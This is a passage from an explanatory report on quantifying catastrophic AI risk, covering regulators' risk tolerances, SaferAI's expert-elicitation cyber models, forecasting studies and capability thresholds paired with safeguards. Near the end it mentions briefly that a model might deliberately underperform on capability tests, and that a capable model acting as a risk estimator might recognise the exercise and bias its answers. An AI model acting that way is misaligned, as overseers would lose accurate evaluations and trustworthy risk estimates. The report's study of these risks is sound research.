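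European transport regulators also use a comparison. They require a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art, a rule that Ziosi and colleagues mention as a parallel. The rule is much safer for trains than for AI because a new train usually replaces an old one, so the total risk does not rise. A new AI model may be used alongside older ones, especially if their weights are public, so the total risk can rise.

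Marginal risk can also leave most of the total risk unattributed to any developer. Suppose three developers each have an independent 50% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The total risk is 87.5%. If any one of them stopped, it would fall to 75%, so each can report a marginal risk of 12.5 percentage points. These add up to 37.5 points, less than half of the total. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, attacks the concept with the example of a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic every month. Nobody would excuse the laboratory because others were equally careless.

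Marginal risk can still be useful for judging a single release. But a marginal limit needs to be paired with an absolute limit on total risk, and somebody has to track that total.

### Choosing the level

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes three main ways in which regulators have chosen their numbers. One uses people's revealed preferences, meaning the risks they already accept in activities like driving. But drivers choose to drive, benefit from the journey and have some control over the danger, none of which is true of somebody who dies in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start. People may also misjudge the odds of a crash, so their behaviour may not show how much risk they would knowingly accept.

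Most regulators seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries, so many of them use the same limit for the risk to one person, 1 in a million per year. This agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because regulators who copy one another will agree whether or not the first one chose well.

There is no agreed risk tolerance for large accidents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a survey by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, in which the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. The ends of this range come from British and Swiss schemes, each of which sets two limits.

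| Limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

The strictest acceptable level is 100,000 times lower than the loosest, so an AI company could choose almost any number by borrowing an official limit. Differences in scope may explain some of the gap, since a limit for one tunnel should be stricter than a limit for a whole country's traffic in dangerous goods. If so, it would also be a mistake to copy a number without its scope.

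Cost-benefit analysis at least addresses AI directly. Suppose that a model brings society $10 billion a year in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The benefits equal the expected losses at a probability of

10^10 ÷ 10^13 = 10^-3 per year

If the catastrophe would cost ten times the estimate, the limit should be ten times lower, and the analyst may be unable to tell which cost is right. The calculation also does not account for who gains and who loses. A company's customers could receive most of the benefits while everyone shares the risk.

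Maritime regulators are unusual in having used cost-benefit analysis systematically to set risk tolerances. They used aviation to work out how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to shipping. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* objects that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it doesn't handle unquantifiable harms well. The method is probably more useful for exposing the assumptions behind a proposed limit than for setting one. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists the lack of clear methods for defining acceptable risk as a limitation of current safety frameworks.

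Setting two limits makes a risk tolerance depend less on any single number. Many industries have schemes like the one the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses for nuclear sites, in which risk between the limits must be as low as reasonably practicable. That typically means adding protection until the cost of adding more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

An AI model in the middle zone might have a yearly chance of 5 in 100,000 of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A new safeguard that lowers the chance to 1 in 100,000 would prevent an average of 0.04 deaths a year, a benefit worth $400,000 if the regulator values a life at $10 million. The developer would clearly have to add the safeguard if it cost $300,000 a year, and clearly would not have to if it cost $100 million. If it cost $2 million, five times the benefit, the developer and the regulator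 could argue at length over whether it was required.

Critics complain that the principle is vague, makes people too cautious and stifles innovation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that the middle zone can trigger other duties instead, such as gathering more information or notifying a regulator. Such duties may suit AI better while risk estimates remain so uncertain.

### Ceilings proposed for AI catastrophe

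Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasons that if the acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is 1 in 10 million per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion (quoted in Whitworth, 2025, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*). In pre-trial testimony in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he put the level humanity would accept "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" and compared it with the background risk from asteroids, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*.

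Russell's figure for a meltdown is much stricter than the US NRC's guideline for core damage, which is 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, but it matches ONR's lower boundary for accidents that kill 100 or more people. His limit for extinction is only 10 to 100 times stricter than his limit for a meltdown, which is a surprisingly small difference. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, from 1 in 10 million per year for 100 deaths, it would be about 1 in 800 trillion per year for eight billion deaths, and nobody could ever show that they had met it. On the other hand, Russell's ceiling would limit each person's risk to at most 1 in 100 million per year, a hundred times below the usual limit for individuals. Asteroids seem a better starting point than meltdowns because they could also cause extinction, although nobody ever decided to accept the risk they pose.

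Russell concludes that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Multiplying the two ends of his range by these factors implies an extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. Whitworth also reports technology executives' estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which range from 10% to 25% with no time period stated. A 10% chance is about 1 in 1,000 per year if spread over a century, but about 1 in 100 per year if spread over a decade.

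Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has asked companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical AI superior to people in every respect. Calculating this probability is different from proposing a ceiling for it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, calls the probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. He supposedly supported the first nuclear test in 1945 after estimating the chance of igniting the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000, though the paper calls the story apocryphal. News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, an archived news report, gives Compton's figure as slightly under 1 in 3 million, about ninety times lower.

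Neither figure would transfer easily to AI, because Compton was considering a single test. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* considers what happens if the occasions on which humans could lose control recur at a regular interval τ and any failure is permanent. If p is the chance of failure each time, the probability of still having control after a time t is

(1 − p)^(t/τ)

If p were 3 in 100,000 and there were one such occasion a day, the chance of losing control would be about 1% in the first year and 10% over ten years.

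The Berkeley work on intolerable risk recommends thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception and discrimination. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe such a threshold as a measurable point at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible, which is closer to a capability threshold than to a yearly probability. They also recommend adequate margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. A numerical tolerance might include a margin by requiring the estimated risk to be no more than a tenth of the limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes larger margins for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse.

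### Who should set the level

Newman and colleagues do not want private companies alone to decide what is safe enough, because everyone bears the risk. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk for food and medicines as well as for nuclear power and aviation. Campos and colleagues would also have regulators set the level through democratically legitimate processes.

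*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also argues that a company setting its own limit has reason to give too little weight to the harm from an AI catastrophe, because much of that harm would fall on people outside the company. Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that governments should set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him calling it "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

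A regulator would have difficulties of its own. Checking a company's risk estimates takes a lot of expertise, and it requires both companies' knowledge of their models and governments' intelligence about possible attackers. A national regulator also answers to one country's voters, although the harm could occur in any other.

Where there is no regulation, Campos and colleagues want developers to state their own tolerances, consult the public and justify any significant departure from other industries' norms. Those norms vary so widely in the Sandia survey that the justification would mean little unless the developer also had to explain why it chose a particular industry for comparison.

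## Estimating the risk of an AI model without a failure record

Once a developer has a risk tolerance, T, it needs to estimate R(c, m, e), the yearly probability of harm from a model given its capabilities (c), safeguards (m) and surroundings (e). AI analysts can structure this calculation as an aircraft engineer would, but they have to use specialists' guesses for most of the failure rates. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a detailed method for doing this in December 2025. Other researchers sort risks into broad bands or ask forecasters directly how likely a catastrophe is.

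### SaferAI's six steps

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses cyberattacks as its main example. Analysts first choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They classify attackers on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states). Combining the categories gives 560 scenarios, too many to model, so SaferAI kept a few that were realistic, common in the past or likely to change with AI. This selection favours kinds of attack that have happened before. SaferAI thinks that is acceptable for a forecast of the next twelve months, because entirely new kinds of attack will probably be a small part of the total in that period.

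The second step breaks each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. The expected yearly harm is

H = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the attempts each makes per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from a success. P needs the most work. SaferAI splits the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and includes a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. P is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given success at the one before. Where an attacker can try two independent routes through a stage, with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is a + b − ab. Routes with chances of 30% and 20% therefore give 44%.

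Analysts next estimate the baseline risk, which means estimating every quantity for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They rely on incident reports and historical rates, and a security expert reviews the result. SaferAI tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities it sent him, and he objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of risk such as benchmark scores. Analysts would learn more from experiments that compare people working with and without an AI model, but these are expensive and soon out of date, while anyone can run a benchmark on each new model. SaferAI looked at more than twenty cybersecurity benchmarks and picked two, according to its account of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find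 a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people, which many attacks depend on.

In the fifth step, experts assess uplift by estimating what each quantity would be if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. This turns a test score into an estimated change in N, A, P or D.

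Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. A computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from the range that expert considers plausible, calculates H, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Taking all the values in each round from the same expert preserves differences in outlook, because an expert who expects AI to help at every stage will give high values throughout. The results can support a statement such as "if a model scores above X, we are 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

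Small increases in several quantities can multiply into a large increase in damage. Suppose that 20 criminal gangs each make 50 attempts a year, that 5% succeed and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The yearly damage is $10 million. With AI, 30 gangs make 60 attempts each, 8% succeed and each success costs $250,000. The damage is now $36 million, 3.6 times as much, although no single quantity has risen by more than 60%. Errors multiply in the same way. If experts overestimate each of the four quantities by 50%, their estimate of the damage will be about five times the true figure.

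### Why experts estimate steps

SaferAI collects the experts' answers with the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first studies a question alone and gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for all four is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers, mainly to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate, and the organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

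A security specialist may have watched hundreds of attempts to break into company networks but has never seen an AI catastrophe. This is the main reason to ask experts about the individual steps of an attack. SaferAI's experts also found narrower questions easier to reason about. Estimating each step also shows where attackers usually fail, and so where a new defence or a better test would help most.

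Splitting an attack into too many steps can make a risk estimate less accurate. Any list of the ways state hackers get into a network will leave some out, though an expert may know roughly how often they succeed. Two experts may also picture different methods at the same small step, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. SaferAI therefore stops splitting when listing the details would introduce more error than asking experts about the outcome directly.

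One ransomware scenario with ten quantities and five levels of AI ability required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, followed by a second round. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating a single scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

### The Cybench study

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step of a cyberattack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware, takes control of its systems and then steals from it or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the chance that the group succeeds in developing and deploying the malware, assuming that the phishing had worked and that the group could use an AI model without restrictions. Professional forecasters in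 another study had put the chance without AI at 25%.

The organisers chose five Cybench tasks and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. For each task, they asked how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest task its AI model could solve.

| Cybench task | What it involves | Fastest human team |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | Analysing a malicious script | 7 minutes |
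| Network Tools | Finding and exploiting a memory error | 42 minutes |
| Unbreakable | Getting around restrictions on input | 2 hours 3 minutes |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | Exploiting the way a program loads stored data | 4 hours 4 minutes |
| Frog WAF | Getting past a strict web firewall | 5 hours 30 minutes |

The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the models of the time, which included OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else in the scenario changed, a 40–65% chance of success would multiply the expected damage by 1.6 to 2.6.

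These estimates come from a small group of experts. Of the twenty invited, eleven accepted, but two could not attend and two more left after the first hour. Seven finished, and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, so the published estimates for the third and fourth tasks come from five people. Participants had fifteen minutes per task, half of it for reading and making a first estimate.

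The experts worked in two groups. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills and would benefit greatly from a model that could solve hard puzzles. Group B thought that real malware development is much messier than a self-contained puzzle, and that few criminals know how to use AI models well. On the fourth task, the three remaining members of Group A gave 55%, 60% and 60%, while both remaining members of Group B gave 33%. The average is 48%, although no one gave a figure between 33% and 55%.

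The members of each group had heard one another's arguments, so the five final answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate with every task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The sample shows only that a few well-informed people expected AI models to help with malware, and better models to help more. It does not establish whether the chance with a very good model is 40% or 65%, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to use these figures to set a capability threshold. The reason for the disagreement may be the study's most useful result. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help and that researchers need tests closer to real attacks.

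### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applied all six steps to nine scenarios: phishing by amateurs, data theft, the sale of stolen logins, attacks that overload websites, ransomware against small and large companies, sabotage of small and large infrastructure, and espionage by states. The study compares attackers without useful AI, attackers with the best models of October 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that solves every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The 2025 models solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench.

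Human experts estimated uplift for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine gave estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different security specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

With the 2025 models, the estimated risk rises in seven of the nine scenarios. It rises most for amateur phishing, because AI models can already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. With a model that solves all the tasks, the estimates are much higher still, but the size of the increase depends heavily on who makes the estimate. For ransomware against small companies, the increase estimated by the human experts can be more than ten times the increase estimated by Claude.

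The risk falls with the 2025 models in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Claude's stated reason was that AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues point to a second cause, in the way the method turns ranges into averages. For quantities without a natural maximum, the mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity ranges from 1 to 50 with a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of 9.8. With AI, the estimator raises the most likely value to 3 but gives a range of only 1 to 10, so the mean drops to 3.8. The calculated risk falls even though the estimator thinks the most likely value has risen. Claude often gave ranges much narrower than the baseline's, so the two decreases are weak evidence that AI reduced risk.

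No single quantity drives the increase across the scenarios. Because the quantities are multiplied together, the researchers use logarithms to divide each increase among them. In the invented gang example, the better chance of success would account for 37% of the rise, the extra gangs for 32%, the greater damage for 17% and the extra attempts for 14%. In the study, the largest contributor varies by scenario, but it is never the number of attempts per attacker. This is a problem for capability thresholds, because a hacking benchmark gives some evidence about an attacker's chance of success but much less about how many new people will take up crime.

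The estimates are very uncertain. The human experts disagreed far more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, and they disagreed more as the imagined model became more capable. In their estimates of total risk, a few extreme simulated results pull the average so high that at least three quarters of the results fall below it. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

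The study also assumes that defenders do not improve and that attackers can use the AI model without restrictions, so it estimates the risk without safeguards. To get R(c, m, e), a developer would have to multiply this estimate by the chance that attackers get past its safeguards, and perhaps allow for better defences too.

A more recent estimate depends just as much on its baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the added cyber harm from a model at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, using baseline annual harm of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion. If added harm is proportional to the baseline, the highest estimate is ten times the lowest. The calculation treats extra attacks as a fraction of existing ones, which would make the estimates too low if AI agents could launch attacks without more human attackers.

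### Using AI models as estimators

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that panels of language models could estimate risk cheaply enough for wide use and fast enough to keep up with new threats. (In a Delphi study, experts make estimates, see one another's answers and estimate again.) In the ransomware scenario that both humans and Claude estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

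Claude's five specialists also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one model playing five roles does not produce five independent opinions. Claude sometimes estimated less uplift for a model that could solve a harder task, despite instructions that such a model could solve all the easier tasks too.

Agreement with human experts would not prove the AI estimates right, because nobody knows whether the experts are right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, adds a concern about circularity, since the estimators are built in the same way as the systems whose risk they estimate, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise the exercise and give biased answers. It seems reasonable to use AI estimates to identify which quantities matter most, and then have human experts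 focus on those.

### Bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment differently. They think new kinds of disaster can't be given a precise probability, so assessors choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, each covering roughly an order of magnitude. The method also covers more than SaferAI's nine scenarios. Assessors work systematically through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system, write down their assumptions, and record the results in a report card.

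For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Suppose that an assessor puts the first between 10% and 100%, the second between 0.1% and 1% per year, and the third between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives a range of

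10^-6 to 10^-3 per year

The invented limit of 1 in 200,000 per year for one scenario at one company falls inside this range, so the assessor cannot tell whether the model complies. If testing shows that the model has the capability, the first probability becomes 1 and the range narrows to between 10^-5 and 10^-3. The model then fails, because even the low end is twice the limit. Very rough estimates can therefore be enough for a decision if the whole range falls on one side of the tolerance.

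A Monte Carlo simulation would usually give a narrower range from the same inputs, because all three values are unlikely to be at their extremes together. This holds only if the errors are independent. An assessor who is too optimistic about one probability may well be too optimistic about all of them, and the wide range allows for this.

Wider coverage produces a long list of scenarios, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* calls potentially overwhelming. SaferAI chose to model fewer scenarios in more depth, and acknowledges that its method does not yet estimate the total risk that a decision-maker would want to compare with a tolerance.

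### Forecasting the catastrophe directly

Some researchers skip the steps and ask for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Respondents estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that risk would change if AI models gained certain abilities. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models had several of these abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

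These forecasts link a capability to a risk in a single question, and a capability threshold depends on that link. They also show how far expert opinion can be from the tolerances that regulators use elsewhere. The two medians differ by 1.2 percentage points, or more than 1 in 100 per year, for an event much worse than the 1,000 deaths used in many official limits.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected more detailed estimates from 272 experts. For each of many risks, the experts distributed probability across severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, over a five-year period. They did this for two scenarios, one of which assumed pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. These estimates suit a tolerance that sets different limits for different severities.

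AI models now also make forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. It defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity. The institute put a similar question to its panel of human experts in May and June 2026.

| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, mid-2026 |
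|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their median forecast for the next twelve months was 0.01%. The figures for 2030 and 2050 imply an average of about 0.3% per year between those dates, roughly thirty times the twelve-month figure, so a company that meets a risk tolerance this year may far exceed it in the 2030s. Assuming faster AI progress than the models had predicted raised their 2030 forecasts by a factor of 1.42.

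In July 2026, an AI model matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting. This is good evidence of skill at questions whose answers people can look up later, but much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe in 2050. A developer would also struggle to use the dashboard for a decision about one model, because the forecasts cover all AI systems together and assume whatever safeguards the forecasters imagine.

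It is not clear whether asking experts directly for the total risk gives better or worse estimates than combining their estimates for each step. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues for asking directly, since experts can then allow for things the calculation leaves out, such as companies spending more on defence once attacks become costly. SaferAI cites older research in which breaking up a question improved the estimates, and worries that experts asked one big question will each imagine a different scenario. The commenter replies that if experts agree on every step but disagree on the total, they must disagree with the risk model, and asking only about steps hides this. He seems right. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and compare the answers, but has lacked the time and money.

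### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers have also had to price attacks with little or no precedent. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required them to do this for hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

An estimate of the losses from a specified attack supplies D, the damage from a success. It can be made without estimating how likely the attack is, so N, A and P would remain as uncertain as before. Insurers' estimates could still help, because damage is one of the quantities on which the experts in the cyber study disagreed most, and insurers have claims data and a financial reason to be accurate. Their figures would need adjusting, because an insurer's loss excludes uninsured damage and may value a death at whatever the policy pays.

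### Judging an estimate

A missing scenario is the easiest fault to overlook in a risk estimate, and it has the same effect as giving that scenario a probability of zero. Jackson and colleagues report that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help compare two safeguards or show that a model is too dangerous, but it cannot show that a model is safe enough. Some of these estimates may not even be lower bounds, because an estimate can leave out some scenarios and exaggerate the risk from others, for example by assuming that attackers have unrestricted access.

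Dependence between stages is harder to check. If an attack has ten stages with a 50% chance each and the stages are independent, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If a single skill determines success at all ten, an attacker who passes the first stage will pass the rest, and half of all attempts succeed. SaferAI tries to avoid wrongly assuming independence by asking experts for the chance of each stage given success at the previous one. The experts then have to imagine how much more skilled than average an attacker who reached that stage would be.

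The simulation treats the four main quantities as independent, although easier attacks should attract more attackers. If AI doubles the chance of success and the number of attackers doubles in response, the harm quadruples. Experts may allow for this when they estimate the number of attackers, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they do.

Analysts can represent such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to set risk thresholds, and notes that they could be added to the paths that Wisakanto and colleagues trace. SaferAI already uses a simple Bayesian network. But every link needs its own estimate, and the number of possible links grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten.

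If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or the model deliberately performs badly, risk estimates based on its scores will be too low in every scenario. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, this possibility would probably outweigh any other uncertainty in the calculation if analysts included it.

When experts disagree, analysts should first check whether the experts were answering the same question. Participants in the Cybench study made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the AI model could solve a task reliably or only once. If the disagreement is real, it helps to compare each expert's estimate with the tolerance separately. The disagreement does not affect the decision if every estimate is above the tolerance, but if the estimates fall on both sides, an average would hide that the experts do not know whether the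 model complies.

Nobody can score the estimated probability of a catastrophe that has not happened, but some of the estimates behind it can be tested. SaferAI could publish a prediction of how much an AI model will help attackers before an experiment that compares attackers with and without the model. Real attacks offer another check, but a noisy one, because AI models and criminals' habits change at the same time and, as Jackson and colleagues note, incident databases rarely record whether AI was involved. SaferAI had not yet compared its risk models with real incidents when it published its account of the project. One of those risk models predicts that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each mid-level criminal group will carry out noticeably more "double extortion" attacks, in which it both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. If security companies see no such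 increase, at least that estimate of how much AI helps these groups will need revising.

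## Deriving a capability threshold from a risk tolerance

A developer that has a risk tolerance and can estimate risk could compare each model's estimated risk with the tolerance before release. If the estimate is above the tolerance, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* calls this using the tolerance directly. Most industries with numerical tolerances work this way.

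A company can also use its risk tolerance indirectly, by deriving a capability threshold from it. The company estimates in advance the risk from models at different capability levels and sets the threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the tolerance. When a new model is ready, staff only have to test its capabilities.

A fresh risk estimate for each model can account for recent changes, such as a new way around the safeguards. But it may take weeks, and the people making it have an incentive to keep it low because a high figure will delay a product. Using estimates indirectly, to set capability thresholds, weakens this incentive because most of the estimating happens before anyone has a particular release to defend. Some incentive remains, since a low estimate still produces a looser threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests giving each step of an attack to a different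 assessor, so that one person might estimate how AI affects the acquisition of a pathogen and another its release. This makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate, but the assessors are more likely to be imagining different attacks.

The paper proposes using direct risk estimates mainly to check whether a capability threshold is badly placed or out of date. An estimate above the risk tolerance might require the company to notify its board or run more tests, but it wouldn't automatically stop the release. Under this proposal, a company could also keep a threshold that its own estimates show to be too loose, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. The exception for distrust seems too generous, because estimates of AI risk are so uncertain that a company could nearly always invoke it. The company would also have little reason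 to be as distrustful of a low estimate.

### Pairing a capability with a safeguard

A capability threshold also has to specify what happens when a model reaches it. Campos and colleagues do this by setting thresholds in pairs. Each key risk indicator (KRI), such as a benchmark score, has a matching key control indicator (KCI), a measurable sign of how well safeguards work. If a model reaches the KRI threshold, the developer must reach the matching KCI threshold.

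Some control indicators concern containment, or how hard the model is to steal. Others concern deployment, such as the number of conversations per month in which users get past the safeguards. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues also want evidence that the model itself will not cause harm. One possible indicator is the share of a neural network's components that researchers can explain, but in early 2025 no method offered strong assurance.

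Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability level and the safeguard level determine the third. A developer that knows its tolerance and its model's capability can work out the minimum safeguards it needs. If it knows its tolerance and what its safeguards can do, it can work out the most capable model it may release. Campos and colleagues expect the second calculation to be more common, because developers have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can vary capability more easily. A developer that cannot reach the required safeguard level must pause development.

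They illustrate the idea with a fictional rule. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, its developer must maintain cyber security level 3 to "keep the risk of causing economic damages below $500M below 1% per year". They presumably mean that the yearly chance of losing $500 million or more should be below 1%, although the wording literally limits only the chance of smaller losses. The rule also doesn't specify whether the $500 million is the cost of one attack or of a whole year's attacks, or whether it includes damage that would have happened without the model.

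The rule's safeguard is also incomplete, because security levels grade how well a developer can protect a model from theft. Level 3 would do little to stop a paying customer from using the model to write malware, so a working rule would also need a deployment indicator. The rule would already be in force, because the nine-scenario cyber study by Murray and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55–60% on Cybench in 2025.

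The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a similar pair of thresholds in companies' policies. Companies use one to identify abilities that could enable extreme harm and the other to decide whether a model with those abilities is safe enough to deploy with safeguards. But the Forum says that estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, which makes it hard to calculate one threshold from the other. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their rule that capability and risk are still hard to link quantitatively.

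### A worked example

The calculation is easy given the inputs. In the following example, the probabilities of producing working malware come from the Cybench study by Murray and colleagues, and all other figures are invented.

Suppose that criminal gangs make 200 attacks a year on large companies. They get into the company's systems in 10% of attacks. Without AI, they then have a 25% chance of developing and deploying working malware, and a 10% chance of reaching their goal if they do. Each success costs the victim $50 million. The expected yearly harm is

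200 × 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.10 × $50 million = $25 million

This amounts to one successful attack every two years.

The developer now needs a tolerance for this scenario. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends starting with a general limit and working out how the scenario relates to the wider category it represents. If the limit on added harm from all AI-assisted attacks on companies is $50 million a year, and this scenario accounts for a fifth of the category, its tolerance is $10 million a year.

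Assume for now that AI affects only the malware step. If p is the chance of producing working malware, the expected harm is $100 million × p, so each extra percentage point adds $1 million. The tolerance therefore allows ten extra points:

p ≤ 0.25 + ($10 million ÷ $100 million) = 0.35

A model that raises the chance of working malware above 35% needs safeguards. The Cybench experts assumed unrestricted access, so the developer has to account for safeguards separately. Suppose that an unprotected model would raise the chance to 45%, and that safeguards keep it from half of the gangs. The gangs with the model succeed 45% of the time and those without it 25% of the time, for an average of 35%. The developer may therefore release the model with these safeguards.

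More generally, if u is the chance of working malware with unrestricted access and s is the share of the uplift that safeguards remove, the developer needs

$100 million × (u − 0.25) × (1 − s) ≤ $10 million

| Share of uplift removed by safeguards | Highest acceptable chance of working malware with unrestricted access |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
| Half | 45% |
| Three quarters | 65% |
| Nine tenths | No limit |

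The last row has no limit because even a model that guaranteed working malware would add only $7.5 million of expected harm.

Removing half the uplift is much harder than blocking half of all malicious requests, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of getting through, 97% of gangs would succeed within five attempts. To stop half of the gangs, the safeguards must block about 93% of attempts if each gang tries ten times, and 99.3% if each tries a hundred times. If somebody publishes a method that always works, s falls to zero and the model with a 45% chance adds $20 million of harm, twice the tolerance. A control indicator based on single requests therefore requires an assumption about how many times attackers will try.

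### From a probability to a benchmark score

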